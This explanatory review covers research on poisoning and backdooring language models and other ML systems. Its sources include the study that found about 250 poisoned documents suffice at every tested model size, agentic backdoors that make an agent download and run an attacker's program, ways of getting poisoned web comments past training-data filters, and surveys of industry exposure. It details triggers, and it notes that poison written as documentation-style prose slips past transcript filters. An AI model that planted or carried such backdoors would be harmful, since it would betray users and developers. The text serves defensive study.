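Language models seemed to have a different protection, their size. Developers first train such a model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of the model's weights, so larger models need more text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of this text. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% in 2024. If that assumption is right, a larger model needs proportionally more poison, and the largest would be practically out of reach.

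Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They describe it as the largest set of pretraining poisoning experiments so far. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

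Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. The intended backdoor was harmless in itself: after the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, the same as when picking each token from 50 equally likely ones. The team had the model continue 300 ordinary passages with the trigger and, as a control, without it. They considered a rise of 50 in perplexity over the control a clear success.

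None of the attacks worked with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the attack worked on models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the two largest models start to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after roughly 150 to 250, so if anything the larger models learned the backdoor sooner.

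The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with a fixed share of 0.1%. The last row is an extrapolation to a much larger training set, which nobody has tested.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
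| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 6 million | 0.000004% |

Under the old assumption, the attacker's work grows in proportion to the training data, about 22-fold from the first row to the fourth. The work stays the same under the new assumption, even as the amount of text in which an attacker could hide something keeps growing.

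Extra clean data may help so little because text without the trigger does little to change a language model's learned response to it, as with the toy classifier's fourth pixel. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned data. Neither explanation has direct support from the experiments.

A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

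The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages at least 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the set:

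$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

For an 80% success rate, the formula gives β = 32 when n is 1,000 and β = 37 when n is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the team observed, so the formula is a poor guide to how many examples an attacker needs. It does show that the amount of clean data had little effect, since a hundredfold increase requires only five more examples from the attacker.

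### Later training and worse behaviour

Anthropic warned that the result might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests has a visible effect only after the model has learned to refuse them.

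That later training may also remove the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text, the language switch slowly became less reliable. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the hidden behaviour. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, and in Pythia it fell almost to zero. The result is encouraging for defenders, but the test favoured them, because a developer has to know what the backdoor does to write the counterexamples. The team said they had not assessed whether backdoors survive realistic later training.

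Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both points together in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. This later training followed the usual stages of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

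The table gives the results after all the later training, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The team counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The later training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file path, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and agents trained without poisoned data never did. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. The most effective documents stated the rule in plain prose, like technical documentation, instead of imitating conversations with an agent, so a filter that looks for transcripts would miss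 them.

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, an 8% chance of success per attempt would be enough to reach 93%, because 1 − 0.92³² = 0.93. For the rare string, about 0.35% per attempt would be enough. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The measure is reasonable for judging the danger, but it doesn't describe what usually happens when the trigger appears.

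Their results don't confirm the fixed number either. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results can't show whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed amount. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, around 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command at least occasionally. A harmful backdoor may therefore sometimes work with about as much poison as Souly and colleagues used, but a reliable one seems to need more.

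*SilentCall* (2026) supports the fixed number of poisoned examples but puts it higher. It reports 161 runs that fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to plant a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, whatever their share of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the run's random starting point. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this test is much narrower than the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

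The number of poisoned examples needed therefore seems to depend on what the backdoor has to do and how the developer trains the model. Even changing the learning rate, the size of each training step, moved the threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 examples to 90. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text changes with its size and over the course of pretraining. The figure of 250 documents was measured for one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. The more general finding, that extra clean data gives little protection, has held up better.

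### Getting text past the filters

In its account of the 2025 study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a web page into the training data, not the number of documents needed, because anyone who could get one page in could simply make it longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for comments on other people's websites. They posted nothing. Instead, they took pages that a public web archive had already collected, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters that developers use. The chance that a comment on a random page ends up in the training data is a product of three numbers:

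$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 = 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of those, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for format, language and quality. That leaves 0.13% of pages. The team points out that Wikipedia makes up a smaller share, 0.067%, of the documents in one large training set.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, of which some 6,300 would have comments, to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But the estimate is optimistic for the attacker because it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker and leaves out moderation, since the comments the team replaced had already got past any moderators. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that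 250 short comments would have the same effect.

Filtering also works better against some kinds of poison than others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues had used, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. Online advertisements, another way to put text on someone else's page, never reached the training data because the extracted text did not include them.

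The team then trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Models of all sizes picked up the bias, but the larger ones kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million weights retained about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million retained under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning text can include opinions about companies but never includes the trigger, so it has fewer chances to correct a backdoor. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different model sizes and training.

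### Downloaded models and altered weights

An attacker who publishes a finished model has none of these problems with data, because they control the whole training set and can easily produce the 1,000 examples in *SilentCall*. The main constraint is secrecy. In those tests, clean data kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger, so an attacker who used more poisoned examples than clean ones risked exposing it.

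The attacker's difficulty is instead getting someone to use the model. One way is to offer an altered copy of a popular network, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues. Users can detect such a copy by checking its hash against the original publisher's, but this does not help if the publisher is the attacker. Users can also monitor the model's behavior. *SilentCall* describes a series of checks on an agent's tool calls that caught every hidden call in its test, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate calls. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms a day.

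The remaining route is to alter a model that is already in service. Qi and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who changes stored weights directly instead of retraining the network, and so needs neither poisoned data nor any involvement in training. A small part of the existing network becomes a detector for the trigger, while the rest works as before. The general idea resembles the two side-by-side networks that Gu and colleagues described.

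The access objection is strongest here, because the attacker must be able to write to the machine that stores the model. Someone with that much access could usually do other damage more easily. A backdoor in the weights might still appeal to an intruder who wants to go unnoticed, since the program doesn't change and the model still passes ordinary accuracy tests. But the weights file does change, so an owner who regularly checks its hash against the original's would find the alteration without knowing the trigger.

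## What practitioners expected and what attackers have done

Several ways to poison data or tamper with a model would cost an attacker very little. But companies have limited security budgets, and in 2020 few planned to spend any of that money on defending their models against attacks.

### Interviews with 28 organisations

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports a Microsoft team's interviews with 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity companies, five healthcare organisations and four government bodies. The team interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each organisation. They went through a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

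| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering training data from a model) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | 0 |
| Attack on the machine learning supply chain | 0 |

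(The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the zero for physical attacks arose because these organisations had no cars or drones to worry about. It doesn't show that anyone had judged such attacks harmless. They also suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. One financial company mentioned Tay. Two choices on the list also overlapped, since the team cited the same paper as its example of both a backdoored model and a supply chain attack.

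All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine learning libraries were already hardened against such attacks.

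The sample was small and left out start-ups, but it was skewed towards security companies, so its respondents should have been better informed than average. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a later study by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 people and also found low awareness, because practitioners put functionality ahead of security.

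### What outsiders can reach

Practitioners may not have known about these attacks, or they may have been right that outsiders couldn't access their systems. To collect evidence on the second possibility, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) anonymously surveyed 271 people who work with AI models between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. About half had models in production.

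Each person described one project. They stated whether third parties could access its training data, weights, inputs and outputs, how many queries an outsider could make, and how much of the training data came from public sources. The team then compared the answers with the requirements of six types of attack. The table splits evasion, their term for adversarial examples, into white-box and black-box forms.

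| Attack | What outsiders must have access to | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor planted through data | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs, without the weights | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
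| Attribute inference (learning a general property of the training data) | Weights | 4.8% |

Each attack was therefore possible against some projects, but most projects were not exposed to most attacks. A quarter gave outsiders no access. These are shares of all 271 respondents, including the many who skipped a question, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

The figure for poisoning could be too high or too low. The questionnaire asked whether outsiders could access the training data, which may overstate the risk because people who can read a dataset can't always change it. The figure may also miss cases where an attacker poisons data at its source before a company collects it, as the researchers who bought expired domains showed was possible. Among people whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public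 sources. Almost half of the whole sample also fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, which could already contain backdoors.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. In an earlier literature survey they used, 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered 10% to 30% of the training data. In their own sample, 30.3% of people used no public data, and another 20.4% used public sources for less than 10% of their data. An attacker who works through public sources and needs to alter 10% of the data would therefore fail against at least half of the projects, and probably against many of the others, because no single attacker controls every public source that a company uses.

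They also stress that few projects fell inside the 10–30% range that researchers study most. This point is weaker, because an attack that needs 10% of the data works at least as well where 75% is open to the attacker. The relevant number is how many projects leave open at least as much data as the attack needs.

Eight of the 11 black-box evasion methods the researchers compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries and another 15.5% allowed fewer than 100. Only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, while 15.6% set no limit, which would let an attacker use any of the methods. The researchers estimated that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could reach between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks work less well against commercial cloud services than research papers claim.

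The survey measured access through queries, so it can miss exposure to physical attacks. A car maker could truthfully answer that outsiders cannot query its detector, even though an attacker could reach it with a sign at the roadside. The survey also predates much of the current use of AI agents, which read material from many outside sources.

Grosse and colleagues found no relationship between knowing about AI security and allowing less access. They suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are known.

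### The cheapest method that works

Another explanation is that attackers have easier options. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly told academics that "real attackers guess". Several of those present took up the point in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), arguing that attackers use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning, and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority.

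They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then examined three cases from industry.

The first system was a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small number of the rest more closely and found tricks that have been known for decades, but no sign that the attackers had computed gradients.

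This supports their argument less than it seems to. The pages were all ones that the detector had marked as uncertain. A really good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so that page would not have been among them.

The second case was Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers block bulk attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and much of this blocking involves no machine learning. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, and a spammer whose message disappears may not learn which layer stopped it or whether a model was involved. Spammers therefore get little feedback they can use to optimise their attacks.

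In the third case, a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. Researchers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal with limited time would probably prefer the third-place team's method.

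Apruzzese and colleagues found that research papers also neglected cost. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

The argument fits the earlier remark that a vandal could just put a bag over a stop sign. It is strongest where a crude method achieves the same result, and weaker where the attacker needs the system to look normal, since the next driver would notice a covered sign. It also does not cover every attack in this field. Handwritten instructions to a robot and a Post-it note that triggers a backdoor require no gradients at the moment of use, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that a malware writer can replace the gradient with trial and error.

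The authors were careful about their title. Their slides end by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### When a defence pays for itself

Defenders have costs too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when a company should replace an ordinary model with a robust one, trained to resist adversarial examples but usually less accurate. Leaving aside the extra cost of training, the two models are equally good when

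$$p\,c_a\,(A - z) = (1-p)\,c_n\,z$$

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. The harm from a successful attack is c_a, and the harm from an ordinary mistake is c_n. The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacks, and the right side is the harm its extra mistakes cause on all other inputs.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary mistake | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
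|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 points |
| 0.1% | 100 times | 8.6 points |
| 0.001% | 100 times | 0.09 points |

(All three rows assume an ordinary model that is 95% accurate. The first is Raff and colleagues' own example.)

They conclude that most companies should not build robust models. This conclusion depends heavily on p, as the last two rows show. They set p largely by judgement, at roughly zero for poisoning. Better evidence about p would have to come from records of what attackers have done.

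### Counting incidents

Kumar and colleagues had asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one that MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps for ordinary hacking. MITRE, Microsoft and others launched such a catalogue, now called ATLAS, in October 2020. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, a training organisation, has since put the number at 57.

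The increase is a poor measure of crime. Part of it comes from MITRE's switch to monthly releases and its effort to add more on language models and agents. Many of the attackers in the case studies were researchers, although CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry, describes theaforementioned studies as "real attacks on real systems". MITRE now grades each technique by its evidence. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means a hostile party has used it in an actual incident.

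Raff and colleagues reviewed the ATLAS cases, along with some well-known papers on attacks described as practical. They dropped cases without independent details and cases that relied on human effort alone, which left eight. In one, researchers extracted a list of trusted text strings from an anti-virus product and found that adding them to malware made the malware look harmless. They reported this to the company, but it is unclear whether criminals ever did the same. In another, academics copied a translation service by querying it. A third was a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, which Raff and colleagues thought would mostly draw attention to the wearer. In a fourth, a badly configured server exposed a face recognition company's code and training data, which would have made an attack possible.

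None of the eight was a poisoning attack by someone without full knowledge of the system, partly because of how Raff and colleagues filtered the cases. The attack on Tay was of this kind, but they excluded it because people had carried it out by hand. If real attackers guess, a list that leaves out guesswork will miss most of them. Vassilev and colleagues do list real poisoning incidents in the American classification of attacks.

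In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeated that there was no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade such systems. It based this on the earlier finding by Apruzzese and colleagues, not on a new search.

### Tyres on bombers

The best-known possible example of a physical attack by a real adversary involves car tyres. In the autumn of 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings. Ukraine was by then using cruise missiles that compare infrared camera images with stored images of the target, and a layer of tyres might prevent a match.

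A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that the US military had confirmed this explanation. The evidence was a remark by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public discussion. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, which she called a "classic unclassified example".

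In the published quotations, Moore describes how tyres on the jets' wings affect a model, but she doesn't claim to know why Russia put them there. Business Insider reported her remark more cautiously, as describing how such a tactic can be used, and noted that some observers thought the tyres were shields against drones. Russia has not explained them, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. An earlier War Zone article described their effectiveness as unknown.

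The deception theory is still more likely, since Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the ground at the same base. But it is an inference, and the missiles' image matching may not involve a trained neural network. If the theory is right, the tyres are the kind of cheap, improvised physical attack that Apruzzese and colleagues would predict. Moore worried that if it takes six months to retrain a model to cope with tyres, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

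### Malicious code in model files

Some reports of "malicious models" concern program code stored in the model file rather than a backdoor in the network. A model file mainly holds weights, but some file formats can also hold code that runs when somebody opens the file. An attacker can use this code to steal passwords or take over the computer, and the model itself may still give correct answers.

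A learned backdoor is stored in a model's weights, so opening the file runs no hidden code. A scanner that looks for suspicious code can catch malware in a model file but not a learned backdoor, and a format that stores only numbers blocks the malware but leaves the backdoor intact. Finding malicious code on a model-sharing site is therefore evidence that criminals use such sites to spread malware, but not that they train backdoors.

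Attackers can also use ordinary malicious code to alter what a model learns. Grosse and colleagues cite attacks in which a tampered software library changes the order of the training data or the model's starting weights. In their survey, 88.8% of respondents used open-source code to develop their models. They add that the attacker first has to get the altered library onto the victim's machine.

### What a lack of incidents can show

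The small number of known incidents could mean that attackers rarely use these methods, that victims don't notice the attacks, or that victims notice but don't report them publicly. All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different findings.

| Explanation | What investigators should then find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely use these methods | Thorough investigations of failures turn up crude tricks and nothing optimised | The phishing pages fit, but that sample left out pages that fooled the detector completely |
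| Victims don't notice | Better tools and random checks uncover attacks that the owners had missed | Most organisations in the 2020 interviews lacked the tools to find out |
| Victims keep quiet | Anonymous surveys and reporting laws reveal more than public databases do | In an earlier survey that Grosse and colleagues cite, practitioners reported cases of poisoning and evasion |

The lack of publicly reported attacks is good evidence against widespread use, but poor evidence against a few dozen attacks on victims who rarely notice or disclose them. As a rough calculation, if victims noticed one attack in ten and disclosed one in ten of those, 1% of attacks would become public. The chance that none became public would then be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, for 50 attacks, and under 1% for 500. If victims instead noticed half of all attacks and disclosed half of those, at least one of 50 attacks would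 almost certainly have become public.

Companies could estimate how often their own systems are attacked by having people carefully check a random sample of a model's answers, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If 3,000 random inputs contain no attack, the true share is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This would rule out constant attacks, but even a rate of 0.1% can justify a robust model if each attack is expensive enough. A random sample would also almost certainly miss a single attack on a single day.

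The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence about backdoors than about physical attacks. Police or passers-by can find a sticker on a road sign, and investigators examine crashes, but a backdoor causes no incident to report until someone triggers it.
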